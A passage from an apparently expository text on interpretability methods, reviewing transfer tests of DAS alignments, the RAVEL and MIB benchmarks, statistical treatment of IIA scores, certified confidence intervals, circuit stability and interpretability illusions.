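Wu and colleagues then changed the prompts. For each check, the next table shows the highest IIA in the IIA map and the map's correlation with the one from the original experiment. A correlation of 1 means that the scores in the two maps rise and fall together across layers and positions.

| Prompts | Best IIA | Correlation with the original map |
|---|---|---|
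| Bracket 5.49 to 8.49, used in training | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Bracket 2.51 to 5.51, new | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Prefix "Price Tagging game!" | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Prefix with a headline about frogs | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Twenty prefixes written by GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| True and False instead of Yes and No | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| The same, without the top three layers at the last token | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Only prompts that Alpaca answers correctly | 0.88 | 0.99 |
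| Only prompts that Alpaca answers wrongly | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The first two rows use the causal model with only the lower bound, so their reference score is 0.90. The other rows use the model with both bounds, so their reference score is 0.86. The last two rows use prompts of the original kind, and their scores were given earlier.

The bracket result is the highest in the table, but it comes from a separate alignment, which Wu and colleagues trained on the first bracket alone. Both brackets are exactly 3.00 wide, and Alpaca answers about 95% of the prompts correctly with either. We therefore don't know from this result whether the alignment would hold for a bracket of another width, or for one on which Alpaca makes more mistakes. We also can't combine it with the prefix results, since no single rotation passed both tests.

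The alignment still worked when Wu and colleagues added a prefix to the prompt and applied the alignment to the amount in its new place, which is evidence that it doesn't depend on a numbered position. Twenty prefixes are much better than one, but they are all short and none contains a price. A prefix such as "Yesterday it cost between 1.00 and 4.00 dollars" would be a harder test, because it contains a second bracket that the network has to distinguish from the first.

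The score for the twenty prefixes is an average, so it could hide a failure on one of them. An average of 0.83 could come from nineteen prefixes with an IIA of 0.86, the same as the original prompts, and one with an IIA of 0.26, or from twenty scores all close to 0.83. Reporting the lowest score along with the average would show which is the case.

On the True and False prompts, the alignment scores well overall, but its IIA drops in the last layers at the final token. Without those layers, the correlation with the original map rises from 0.87 to 0.92. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the network combining the comparison with the answer word only near the end. Before that point, the same directions work for both pairs of answer words. Directions from the last layers seem to encode something closer to "say Yes", which is little help when the answer should be True. A claim about the comparison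 should therefore exclude these layers, even though they score well on the original prompts.

The paper's text describes smaller drops than its results show. For the True and False prompts, it reports a 1% drop, although the best IIA fell from 0.86 to 0.83. The 1% figure makes sense if one compares 0.83 with Alpaca's task accuracy on the same prompts, which is 84%. Comparing the two IIA values measures how much accuracy the alignment lost, while comparing IIA with task accuracy measures how close the alignment comes to the usual ceiling on those prompts. Both comparisons are useful, so a report should state which one it uses.

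Taking the highest value in each map is also a small refit, because the best layer and token on the new prompts may differ from the best on the old ones. The high correlations make a large shift unlikely for the prefixes, but it would be cleaner to choose one layer and token in advance, such as the best pair on the discovery prompts, and report its score on each set of test prompts.

### Controls with random rotations and random networks

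In the first of two controls, Wu and colleagues kept the learned boundaries but replaced the learned rotation with a random one. The IIA was 0.53, compared with 0.83 for the learned rotation, so swapping the same number of dimensions in arbitrary directions is not enough to produce the higher IIA.

The second control replaced Alpaca with a randomly initialised network, which can't do the task. A search with millions of adjustable entries can still find a partial match in such a network. The best IIA on the discovery prompts was 69%, slightly above the 66% from always guessing the most common answer. The search had found a way to make the network produce the right words on those prompts, but it didn't work on the changed ones. IIA there fell to 0%, far worse than guessing between Yes and No, so the network was presumably producing some other word.

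This is probably the study's best argument for running transfer tests. On the discovery prompts, the random network's score could be mistaken for a weak but real alignment, and it is close to the scores of the two rejected causal models (0.70 and 0.72). On new prompts, this apparent alignment disappears. However, the control only separates a trained network from an untrained one, so we can't use it to decide which of two explanations of the trained network is right.

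Wu and colleagues also ran every search with three random seeds and reported the best, reasoning that a search can get stuck in a poor solution and so the best seed is closest to the alignment they were looking for. This is a sensible way to test whether a good alignment exists, but the scores slightly overestimate what one search will find. If scores were normally distributed across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02 (an invented figure), the best of three would on average be about 0.017 above the mean, which is more than half of the drop from 0.86 to 0.83.

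All of these results come from one task in one model. Wu and colleagues varied the brackets, the surrounding text and the answer words one at a time, but the task was always to determine whether an amount lies between two prices.

### New entities and new templates

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests two kinds of transfer separately. It uses facts about five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each entity has several attributes. A city, for example, has a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The benchmark includes 3,552 cities and 150 templates for prompts about them, some in the style of computer data.

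The aim is to find directions that carry one attribute and leave the others alone. Suppose the base is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is "Tokyo is a large city". Swapping the directions for the continent should change the answer from Europe to Asia. If the base is "People in Paris speak", the same swap should leave the answer as French. Huang and colleagues call the share of successes on the first kind of test Cause and on the second kind Iso, short for isolation. The overall score is their average:

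$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

RAVEL divides the data in two ways. In the entity setting, half of the entities are for training, and the test uses entities left out of the search, in the same templates. In the context setting, the entities stay the same and the test uses new templates. Huang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, and four are enough to show the pattern.

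| Method | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole vector | 0.405 | 0.395 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.486 | 0.468 |
| DAS | 0.565 | 0.573 |
| Multi-task DAS | 0.601 | 0.656 |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Multi-task DAS is DAS with an added training goal of leaving the other attributes unchanged. Ordinary DAS lacks this goal, and the directions it found for a city's continent also changed the time zone in 62% of cases.

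These scores should also be compared with the score of a swap that has no effect. Such a swap would have a perfect Iso on prompts that the model answers correctly. Its Cause would be low, but not always zero because two cities can share a continent, so its overall score would be at least 0.50. Compared with that baseline, the DAS score of 0.573 on new templates is modest, and the sparse autoencoder's score is lower than the baseline.

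New entities and new templates can reveal different failures. Huang and colleagues found that the directions multi-task DAS learned in early layers had a low Cause on new entities. From about layer 8 the Cause was fairly high, and Iso rose from 0.5 to 0.8 between layers 8 and 16. A plausible explanation is that early layers mostly record which city the prompt names, and later layers retrieve facts about it. A search in an early layer could then learn a separate response for each training city without finding anything that represents continents in general. New templates would not expose this, because they contain the same cities. Conversely, directions that work for any city might depend on the wording of the training templates and fail on new ones. A new city in a new template would test for both failures at once.

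RAVEL is less useful for measuring how much an alignment's score drops on new prompts. The main results don't include a score for familiar entities in familiar templates, so the drop can't be calculated from them. Huang and colleagues also scored every layer on the test data and reported the best one, which gives each method the same kind of advantage as choosing the best cell of an IIA map after seeing the results. This matters less for ranking the methods, which is the benchmark's main purpose.

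### Results on newer models

Mueller and colleagues included RAVEL's city data in their MIB benchmark and ran it on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Half of the source prompts are Wikipedia sentences that mention a city, and the base prompts ask about an attribute of a city. An alignment can therefore only do well if activity from an ordinary sentence has the right effect in a question. The benchmark also covers multiple-choice questions and addition. The table shows the IIA of DAS at the best layer, with the best score for swapping the whole vector in brackets.

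| Task and variable | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cities: continent | 0.85 (0.62) | 0.83 (0.62) |
| Cities: country | 0.67 (0.57) | 0.64 (0.53) |
| Cities: language | 0.70 (0.56) | 0.70 (0.57) |
| Questions about colours: position of the right answer | 0.93 (0.77) | 0.91 (0.68) |
| School science questions: position of the right answer | 0.88 (0.74) | 0.84 (0.72) |
| Addition: carrying a one | 0.35 (0.35) | 0.65 (0.45) |

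The scores for cities aren't comparable to the earlier ones for Llama 2, although they look better. MIB covers only three attributes of cities, while the RAVEL scores average over all five types of entity. MIB also gives one score per attribute instead of separate scores for new entities and new templates. As in RAVEL, half of the base prompts ask about an attribute that should stay the same, so a swap with no effect would score about 0.50.

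The multiple-choice tasks contain a stricter version of the test with True and False. The causal model first computes the position of the right answer in the list, then returns the letter at that position. Suppose the base has the options A, B, C and D, with D right, and the source has Q, R, S and T, with R right. After the swap, the network should answer B, the second letter in the base, if the swapped directions carry the position, or R if they carry the letter. DAS found directions that usually gave the answer expected for position, so position seems to be a real variable in these models, separate from the answer letter.

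The same causal model covers the colour questions and the science questions, so they suit a transfer test. But Mueller and colleagues learned a new alignment for each task, so the high scores on both don't show whether the same directions encode the position in both kinds of question. Someone could test this by freezing the alignment learned on the colour questions, which are simple and artificial, and scoring it on the science questions, which come from real school tests.

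For addition, DAS does no better in Gemma 2 than swapping the whole vector, and Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of success in Llama 3.1. They suggest that the models may not use a variable for carrying, or may store it in a form that no rotation can isolate. A transfer test can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it needs an alignment that works on the discovery prompts, and there is hardly one here.

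MIB does enforce one part of the procedure. Researchers upload their finished alignment and MIB scores it on private test prompts, so they can't adjust the rotation or pick a better layer afterwards. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used this system. Only one team entered the part on causal variables. It submitted two methods and improved on the earlier results, partly by replacing the rotation with non-linear functions.

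The private test set for the sentences about John and Mary keeps the familiar pattern, and the one for the colour questions has only 50 prompts, compared with 110 in the training set. A high score in the competition therefore doesn't show whether a method's alignment works with other wordings. The organisers could test this through the same upload system by adding private prompts with new templates, longer contexts or other answer words, and publishing a separate score for each kind.

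## Reading the scores: level, correlation, variance and confidence

A transfer test on twenty contexts, seven layers and ten token positions produces 1,400 IIA values. Researchers usually summarize them with the highest IIA, the correlation between two IIA maps and an average over contexts. Any of these can be high even when the alignment fails on some prompts.

### Level

An IIA of 0.83 has no fixed meaning, because the score of a worthless alignment and the best score one can expect both depend on the prompts. A rescaled score shows where the IIA lies between the two:

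$$\text{rescaled IIA} = \frac{\text{IIA} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

The baseline is usually the IIA with a random rotation, and the ceiling is the model's task accuracy on the same prompts. A rescaled score of 0 means the learned rotation does no better than a random one, and 1 means it reaches task accuracy. Wu and colleagues colour their IIA maps on a similar scale. At layer 10, token position 75, their causal model with both bounds has an IIA of 0.83, a baseline of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.85, which gives 0.30/0.32 = 0.94. The best IIA for the midpoint model is 0.70, with a baseline of about 0.60 and the same ceiling, which gives 0.10/0.25 = 0.40. Rescaling therefore widens the gap between the two explanations from 0.13 to about 0.54.

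The result depends on the baseline. The caption of their main map lists both the random rotation and a guesser that always gives the most common answer. In another experiment, that guesser scored 66%. If it scored the same here, the two rescaled scores would be 0.89 and 0.21 instead of 0.94 and 0.40. The ranking would stay the same, but anyone comparing rescaled scores from two papers has to check that both used the same baseline.

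Rescaling matters most when the baseline changes between contexts, because the same raw score can then correspond to different rescaled scores. For a network that answers every prompt correctly, the ceiling is 1.00. The baseline, which is the score of a swap with no effect, was calculated earlier as 0.59 with the bracket 5.49 to 8.49 and 0.74 with the bracket 2.51 to 5.51. If an alignment had an IIA of 0.85 with both brackets, its rescaled score would be 0.63 with the first and 0.42 with the second.

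Dividing by a small number also magnifies errors. With a baseline of 0.74 and a ceiling of 1.00, an error of 0.02 in the IIA becomes an error of 0.08 in the rescaled score. The formula fails when the ceiling is below the baseline. On the prompts that Alpaca answers wrongly, the ceiling (task accuracy) is zero, so the IIA of 0.71 would become −0.42 despite being above a baseline of 0.50. It's best to print the IIA, the baseline and the ceiling next to the rescaled score.

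### Correlation between two maps

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores in two maps follow a straight line. If *x* and *y* are the IIA values of the same cell in the old and new maps, and a bar marks the average over all cells, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\;\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The correlation compares only the patterns of the two maps, because subtracting the averages removes each map's overall level and dividing by the denominator removes the size of its variations. For example, if one map has the values 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 and a second has 0.5, 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7, each cell in the second is half as far above 0.5 as the matching cell in the first. The points therefore lie on a straight line and the correlation is 1. But the peak has fallen from 0.9 to 0.7, so with a baseline of 0.5 the alignment has lost half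 of its effect.

A high correlation is evidence that the alignment works best in the same places as before, but it doesn't measure how well the alignment works there. For the prompts Alpaca answered wrongly, the map correlates with the original at 0.84, although the best IIA is 0.15 lower than in the main experiment.

Cells near the baseline can also dominate the correlation. Suppose a map has 70 cells, and the alignment has no effect in 60 of them, which all score 0.50 on both old and new prompts. Of the other ten, five score 0.90 on the old prompts and 0.80 on the new ones, and five score 0.80 on the old prompts and 0.90 on the new ones. The correlation is 0.95 over all 70 cells, but −1 over the ten where the alignment works, because the higher-scoring five on the old prompts are the lower-scoring five on the new ones. The high correlation comes from the difference between cells where the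 alignment works and cells where it doesn't, which even a fairly poor transfer would preserve.

When very few cells work, sampling noise in the other cells can lower the correlation between two maps even though the alignment hasn't changed. If one of the 70 cells scores 0.90 and the rest differ from 0.50 only through independent sampling noise, with 1,000 pairs per cell, the correlation between two such maps is about 0.90 rather than 1.

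Averaging the maps before computing the correlation makes it higher. Wu and colleagues averaged the IIA maps for the twenty prefixes, and the average correlated with the original map at 0.99. If the twenty maps differed from the original in unrelated ways, each could correlate with it at only 0.80 and their average would still reach 0.99, because the differences would largely cancel. Computing a separate correlation for each prefix avoids this.

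A more useful comparison includes only the cells that clearly beat the baseline on the discovery prompts. Researchers can fix this set before the transfer test, then report the correlation within it and the average change in IIA. In the example with ten working cells, the average change is zero but the correlation is −1, so a reader would see that individual cells' scores had changed.

### Variance between contexts

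In an invented example, researchers score a fixed alignment in 20 contexts, with 50 pairs in each. The mean IIA is 0.83, and the standard deviation of the 20 scores is 0.09.

Part of that spread would appear even if the alignment worked equally well everywhere, because 50 pairs give only a rough estimate of each context's IIA. With a true IIA of 0.83 in every context, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of

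$$\sqrt{\frac{0.83 \times 0.17}{50}} \approx 0.053$$

A spread of 0.09 would then occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments, so the contexts almost certainly differ. Variances add up, while standard deviations don't, so the contexts themselves account for

$$\sqrt{0.09^2 - 0.053^2} \approx 0.073$$

This changes how precisely we know the mean. If all 1,000 pairs were independent, the standard error of the mean would be √(0.83 × 0.17 / 1,000) ≈ 0.012. But the 50 pairs from one context share whatever makes that context easy or hard, so they provide less information about contexts in general. A *clustered standard error* allows for this by treating each context as a single observation. When every context has the same number of pairs, it is simply the standard deviation of the context scores divided by the square root of their number:

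$$\frac{0.09}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.020$$

The 95% interval for the mean then runs from about 0.79 to 0.87 instead of 0.81 to 0.85. The 1,000 pairs estimate the mean about as precisely as 350 independent pairs would. The smaller standard error is still right for a claim about these 20 contexts, but researchers usually want to draw conclusions about contexts they haven't tested.

More pairs per context help much less than more contexts, as the same invented figures show:

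| Contexts | Pairs per context | Pairs in total | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.012 |

Using ten times as much computing on the same 20 contexts lowers the standard error by 0.003, while spreading the original 1,000 pairs over 100 contexts lowers it by 0.006 without any extra computing. But ten pairs per context are far too few to tell which contexts the explanation fails in, so the best design depends on whether the researchers want to identify those contexts or estimate the mean precisely.

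Number pairs can also form clusters. Using the same 50 pairs in every context makes comparisons between contexts fairer, but a difficult pair then lowers all 20 scores at once. The standard error over contexts leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of numbers. Researchers can estimate both sources of uncertainty by resampling the contexts and the number pairs together.

### The worst context and the ones nobody tested

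An average can hide a single failing context, as the earlier example with twenty prefixes showed, and so can a standard deviation. A standard deviation of 0.073 could describe 20 contexts with IIAs scattered mildly around 0.83, or 19 with an IIA of about 0.85 and one with 0.52, barely above a baseline of 0.50. Only the lowest score distinguishes the two cases. A claim that the alignment holds across a range of contexts covers all of them, so one clear failure counts against it however high the mean is.

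The lowest of many scores is also low partly by chance. If all 20 contexts had a true IIA of 0.83, the lowest measured score would on average be about 0.73. So researchers should score a context again on new pairs before they call it a failure. The second score doesn't have this bias, because they chose the context before scoring the new pairs.

Even if every tested context passes, some untested ones may fail. If a share *f* of all contexts in the population would fail, the probability that 20 randomly chosen contexts all pass is (1 − *f*)²⁰, which equals 5% when *f* is about 0.14. So after 20 passes out of 20, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 14%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 passes with no failures, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

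The calculation assumes that the contexts are a random sample from the population in the claim. Twenty whimsical sentences from GPT-4 are at best a random sample of the whimsical sentences GPT-4 writes, not of prompts in general. A deliberate search for failing prompts can find rare failures much faster than random sampling, but the failure rate among the prompts it tries does not estimate how common failures are in the population.

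### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Standard errors like those above are approximations, and they assume that researchers fixed the number of tests beforehand. In practice, people look at the results as they arrive, stop when the result seems clear, or run more tests where something went wrong. Asiaee's proposed framework, Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF), provides intervals that remain valid under these conditions. Researchers declare the distributions of inputs and interventions, and estimate θ, the expectation over them introduced earlier, by averaging the results of *n* tests.

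The simplest interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only independent tests and scores between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\big|\hat\theta_n - \theta\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and 1,000 tests give an interval of ±0.043. Narrowing it to ±0.02 takes about 4,600 tests. If researchers pick the best of 70 cells in a map, they can divide δ by 70 to allow for the selection, which widens the interval for 1,000 tests to ±0.063.

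For a claim about contexts in general, 4,600 independent tests means drawing a new context for each test. With 20 contexts of 50 pairs each, Hoeffding's inequality applies only to the 20 context averages and gives an interval of ±0.30, which is so wide that it can support hardly any claim. It is much wider than the ±0.04 from the clustered standard error because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the possibility that the alignment works perfectly in some contexts and not at all in others.

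#### Looking more than once

A 95% interval for a fixed number of tests has a 5% chance of missing the true value. Researchers who compute a new interval after every hundred tests, and stop at the first one they like, give it many chances to miss. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each *n*, that all contain the true value at the same time with probability 1 − δ. Asiaee's simplest version divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points:

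$$\delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

These shares add up to δ, so it doesn't matter when the researchers stop. But after 1,000 tests the interval is ±0.095 instead of ±0.043, and narrowing it to ±0.02 takes about 31,000 tests instead of 4,600.

A second version, which relies on betting, is usually far cheaper. For each candidate value *m* of the true mean, one imagines a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets before every test on whether the score *Y* will be above or below *m*. After *n* tests the gambler has

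$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_t\,(Y_t - m)\big)$$

where the bet λ depends only on earlier results and lies between −½ and ½. If *m* is the true mean, the bets are fair, and the probability that the gambler ever has 20 units is at most 5%. The method therefore rules out every *m* for which the gambler has reached 20.

If *m* = 0.90 and a network passes every test, the largest permitted bet multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 1.05 each time, and the money exceeds 20 after 62 tests. When Asiaee compared a network with an unaltered copy of itself, the method needed 64 tests to establish that agreement was at least 0.90, slightly more than 62 because the gambler starts with smaller bets. A single check planned in advance would need 29 successes in a row, so being able to check after every test roughly doubles the number of tests needed in this case.

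Asiaee tested both versions in 500 simulated runs per setting, including runs where the interval was checked after every ten tests and testing stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The Hoeffding intervals always contained the true value, so they are wider than necessary. The betting intervals contained it in 93% to 100% of runs, which met or exceeded the stated confidence level in every setting.

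#### The experiments on digits and on GPT-2

Asiaee tested several reduced versions of the digit-recognition network mentioned earlier, which learned from a standard dataset called MNIST. The score was how often a reduced network agreed with the original under matching swaps. With a 10% chance of a swap for each unit, the number of tests needed to establish agreement of at least 0.90 was as follows:

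| Reduced network | Estimated agreement | Tests, Hoeffding | Tests, betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 256 units that vary most | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| 256 units, after merging similar ones | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| The 128 units that vary most | 0.917 | More than 10,000 | 4,725 |
| The 64 units that vary most | 0.633 | Never | Never |

The third row shows that the amount of testing needed depends mostly on how far the true value is from the threshold. At a 50% swap rate, none of the reduced networks scored close to 0.90.

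Comparing two explanations on the same tests takes fewer tests than estimating each one separately. At the 50% swap rate, the disagreement rate with the original was 0.033 lower for the merged network with 256 units than for one with 256 randomly chosen units. The Hoeffding interval for this difference (±0.067) included zero, but the betting interval (±0.016) did not. The same approach works for comparing old and new wording. In an invented example, 1,000 number pairs give an IIA of 0.86 in the old wording and 0.83 in the new one, because 40 pairs that succeeded now fail and 10 that failed now succeed. The standard error of the difference is 0.007 if researchers compare the two results for each number pair, and 0.016 if they treat the two sets of results as unrelated.

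Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small on the sentences about John and Mary. Each circuit's score was the share of the model's preference for the right name that returned after restoring the circuit's heads in a run on a corrupted prompt. The average scores were all between 0.959 and 0.972. After 2,000 tests, the Hoeffding intervals were ±0.070 and the betting intervals were ±0.005. It took 357 tests to establish an average score of at least 0.95 for the largest circuit and 840 for the smallest.

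These intervals are very narrow, but a circuit with three heads recovered 0.964, slightly more than the 0.959 recovered by a circuit with seven. A certified recovery above 0.95 therefore can't show whether a circuit is complete or help us choose between circuits that all pass. Asiaee acknowledges that the framework makes an estimate reliable but can't establish that the score measures the right thing.

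#### Choosing interventions as one goes

Researchers who notice a failure often want to run more tests like it. A plain average would then be too low, because the failures would be overrepresented. CIF corrects this by giving each test the weight

$$w = \frac{\text{probability of the intervention under the declared distribution}}{\text{probability with which the researchers actually chose it}}$$

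For example, suppose 10% of sources in the declared distribution have an amount very close to one of the bounds, and the alignment has an IIA of 0.50 with these sources and 0.90 with the others. Its IIA for the whole distribution is 0.86. If researchers use near-bound sources in half of their tests, the plain average falls to 0.70. Weighting those tests by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the others by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 brings the average back to 0.86.

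CIF always takes a fixed share of the tests from the declared distribution so that no weight becomes very large. When that share is 70%, as in most of Asiaee's experiments, no weight can exceed 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43.

Adaptive sampling did not save tests overall. Asiaee compared random sampling with a method that favoured units involved in earlier failures, over five runs each. To show that a network with an agreement of about 0.55 was below 0.70, random sampling needed a median of 88 tests and the adaptive method 118, although the adaptive method was faster in three of the five runs. To show that a network with an agreement of about 0.92 was above 0.90, the medians were 1,217 for random sampling and 3,800 for the adaptive method. The main benefit of reweighting is that researchers can target failures without distorting their estimate.

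The theorem on adaptive sampling holds when researchers adapt the interventions, but only if they draw the inputs independently from the declared distribution. In transfer tests the base prompt counts as the input, so researchers can sample difficult sources more often, but not difficult wordings of the base prompt, which are often what they most want to examine. Similar weights would probably work for base prompts if researchers knew how common each wording is in the declared population, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

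No interval covers prompts outside the declared population. If the claim is about English pricing prompts with up to 15 words of added text, 4,600 tests can estimate the IIA for those prompts to within 0.02. The IIA for German prompts, or for prompts with a page of added text, could still be anything from 0 to 1, and running more of the same tests would not narrow that range.

### When the explanation itself depends on the sample

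All of these intervals treat the alignment or circuit as fixed. A different set of discovery prompts might have produced a different one, and researchers can't tell whether it would have from the score of the one they found.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much circuits vary when the dataset is resampled. They made 100 new datasets by drawing examples from the original with replacement (the bootstrap) and searched for a circuit on each. For the search they used edge attribution patching, a family of methods that use gradients to estimate how much the output would change if the activity on a single connection were replaced. They then compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them.

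Averaged over three models and three tasks (with one combination missing), the index was 0.56 for bootstrap samples, 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. It seems odd that repeating the search on examples from the same dataset changes the circuit more than paraphrasing does. The paraphrase average leaves out the subject-verb agreement task, but that doesn't explain the gap, because the averages over the five combinations shared by all three conditions are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. The conditions probably differ in other ways too. For the sentences about John and Mary in Llama 3.2 1B, the circuit and the full model gave different answers in 66% of cases with bootstrap samples but only 15% with new datasets. Such a large difference is hard to attribute to resampling alone, so the figures don't show that circuits are robust to paraphrase.

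The bootstrap result is still useful as a baseline for refitting. Suppose researchers find one circuit on the old prompts and another on the new ones, and the two have a Jaccard index of 0.5. This doesn't establish that the mechanism changed, because two searches on the old prompts alone might differ just as much. Researchers should measure the overlap between searches on the old prompts before interpreting the overlap between old and new. They should do the same check for DAS by running a new search on each resampled set of discovery prompts and scoring each resulting alignment on the test prompts.

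Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean index above 0.8, over at least 100 bootstrap samples, as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement passes. The threshold is hard for small circuits to meet. Two circuits with seven connections each that differ in one share six of eight distinct connections, which gives an index of 0.75. The index also gives marginal connections the same weight as crucial ones, so a circuit would score badly if its crucial connections stayed the same but its marginal ones kept changing.

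Both the prompts and the method contribute to the instability. For GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues also computed the effect of each connection exactly, by replacing its activity and running the network again. The standard deviation of that effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With the gradient estimates, it was often larger than the mean.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) presents a technique that reduces the part of the variance that comes from the method. The usual technique moves the input in small steps from one prompt to the other, averages the gradient over the steps and multiplies that average by the total change in a connection's activity. The new version multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activity during that step, which is more accurate when the activity changes unevenly. On samples of 1,000 examples,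 the circuits it found overlapped at least as much as those from the usual technique, and often more.

Better scoring did not remove the differences between templates. When the researchers searched for a circuit for each subject-verb prompt in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and the circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. The researchers conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since nobody can list all the templates. The overlap figures don't fully support that conclusion, because circuits with different connections can still do the same job, as Makou and colleagues found for copying. But an average over mixed templates can hide real differences. This may also help explain the high index for paraphrases in the earlier study. If every dataset contains a similar mix of wordings, the average circuit can stay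 the same even though the model uses different connections for each wording.

They also explain why a circuit's faithfulness can look terrible on single prompts. They measure *unfaithfulness*, the distance between the faithfulness ratio and 1, and found values as high as 20 on individual prompts. The extreme values mostly occurred where the full model's effect, the denominator of the ratio, was close to zero. For example, if the full model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, unfaithfulness is 20 although the effects differ by only 0.20. If the effects are 0.80 and 0.50, the difference is larger (0.30), but unfaithfulness is only 0.38. A search for the worst context by this measure would therefore tend to find prompts on which the model barely shows the behaviour. Reporting the difference alongside the ratio prevents this mistake.

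Researchers' choices can affect the result even more than the sample does. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) searched for circuits in GPT-2 small on the sentences about John and Mary, using 15,840 combinations of published settings. These settings included the search objective, the way of disabling components, the evaluation metric, the size threshold and the sample of prompts. About half of the combinations produced a circuit, and two of these circuits typically shared 4% of their connections. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers responsible for the behavior. The statement named early layers for 48% of the circuits and late layers for 44%.

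Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. This fell to 59.4% when they shared an evaluation metric, but only to 73.1% when they shared a sample of prompts. Combinations with the same sample still differ in their other settings, which is enough to change most statements, so the small drop doesn't show that the sample hardly affects the circuit. Measuring the effect of the sample on its own would require fixing everything else, as Méloux and colleagues did. The study also covers only one model and one task, and the surviving circuits are an uneven selection because one metric lost fewer than 1% of its combinations and another lost 78%.

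Mahale's comparison of discovered and random circuits shows that a pooled average can mislead. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones led to different statements in 27% of pairs and the random ones in 42%. When all sizes were pooled, random circuits seemed more consistent than the discovered ones, with different statements in 67.7% of pairs. This is because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component of GPT-2 small, so all such circuits lead to the same statement.

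## Ruling out artefacts of the search and the intervention

An explanation can get a precise, stable score and still misdescribe the model. DAS searches for directions along which swapping activations changes the answer as predicted, and it selects them even if the model doesn't use them on ordinary prompts. The swap can also put the network into a state that no prompt would produce. Transfer tests expose some of these artefacts, but others produce the predicted changes just as well on new prompts.

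### Swaps that open an unused pathway

Suppose the activity at some place in a network consists of two numbers. The first is −1 for the base prompt and 1 for the source prompt, but no later part of the network reads it. The second is 0 on every prompt, but later layers do read it and would change the answer if it rose to 1. On ordinary prompts, this place therefore has no influence on the answer.

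| What the researchers swap | Base after the swap | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (1, 0) | None, because no later layer reads it |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | None, because it is 0 in both prompts |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | None |
| The diagonal, along which both numbers rise equally | (0, 1) | The answer changes |

The base lies at −0.71 along the diagonal and the source at 0.71. Copying the source's value moves the base by 1 in both numbers, from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The difference in the first number has activated the second one. If α is the angle between the swapped direction and the axis of the first number, then

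$$\text{change in the second number} = (\text{difference in the first number}) \times \cos\alpha\,\sin\alpha$$

This is largest at 45 degrees, so a search that rewards a change of answer will tend towards the diagonal.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. In their terms, the first direction is causally disconnected and the second is dormant. MLP blocks have many directions that could form such pairs. In GPT-2 small, each block computes 3,072 activations and compresses them into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on its output.

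They tested for the illusion with the sentences about John and Mary. The variable was whether the repeated name comes first or second, and base and source differed only in the order of the names. After the swap, GPT-2 should therefore complete the sentence with the wrong name. They used DAS to learn one direction in the MLP block of layer 8 and another in the residual stream, the main vector that each layer passes to the next. Earlier work had found that this MLP block contributes very little to the task. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

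| What they swapped | MLP block, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the MLP block, swapping along the learned direction removes almost half of the preference, although swapping the whole vector slightly strengthens it. Most of the effect disappears when the part of the direction that doesn't affect the block's output is removed. The residual stream has neither problem, but its last row is only approximate because every direction there is read by some later component. Makelov and colleagues therefore counted a direction as disconnected if the three attention heads known to copy the name don't read it.

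These scores come from a transfer test. The search used two sentence templates, and the test used a third, with new names, objects and places. The artefact survived, presumably because GPT-2 stores the order of the names in much the same way in all three templates. But the new template was similar to the old ones, since all three begin with "Then" and the two names, in the same token positions.

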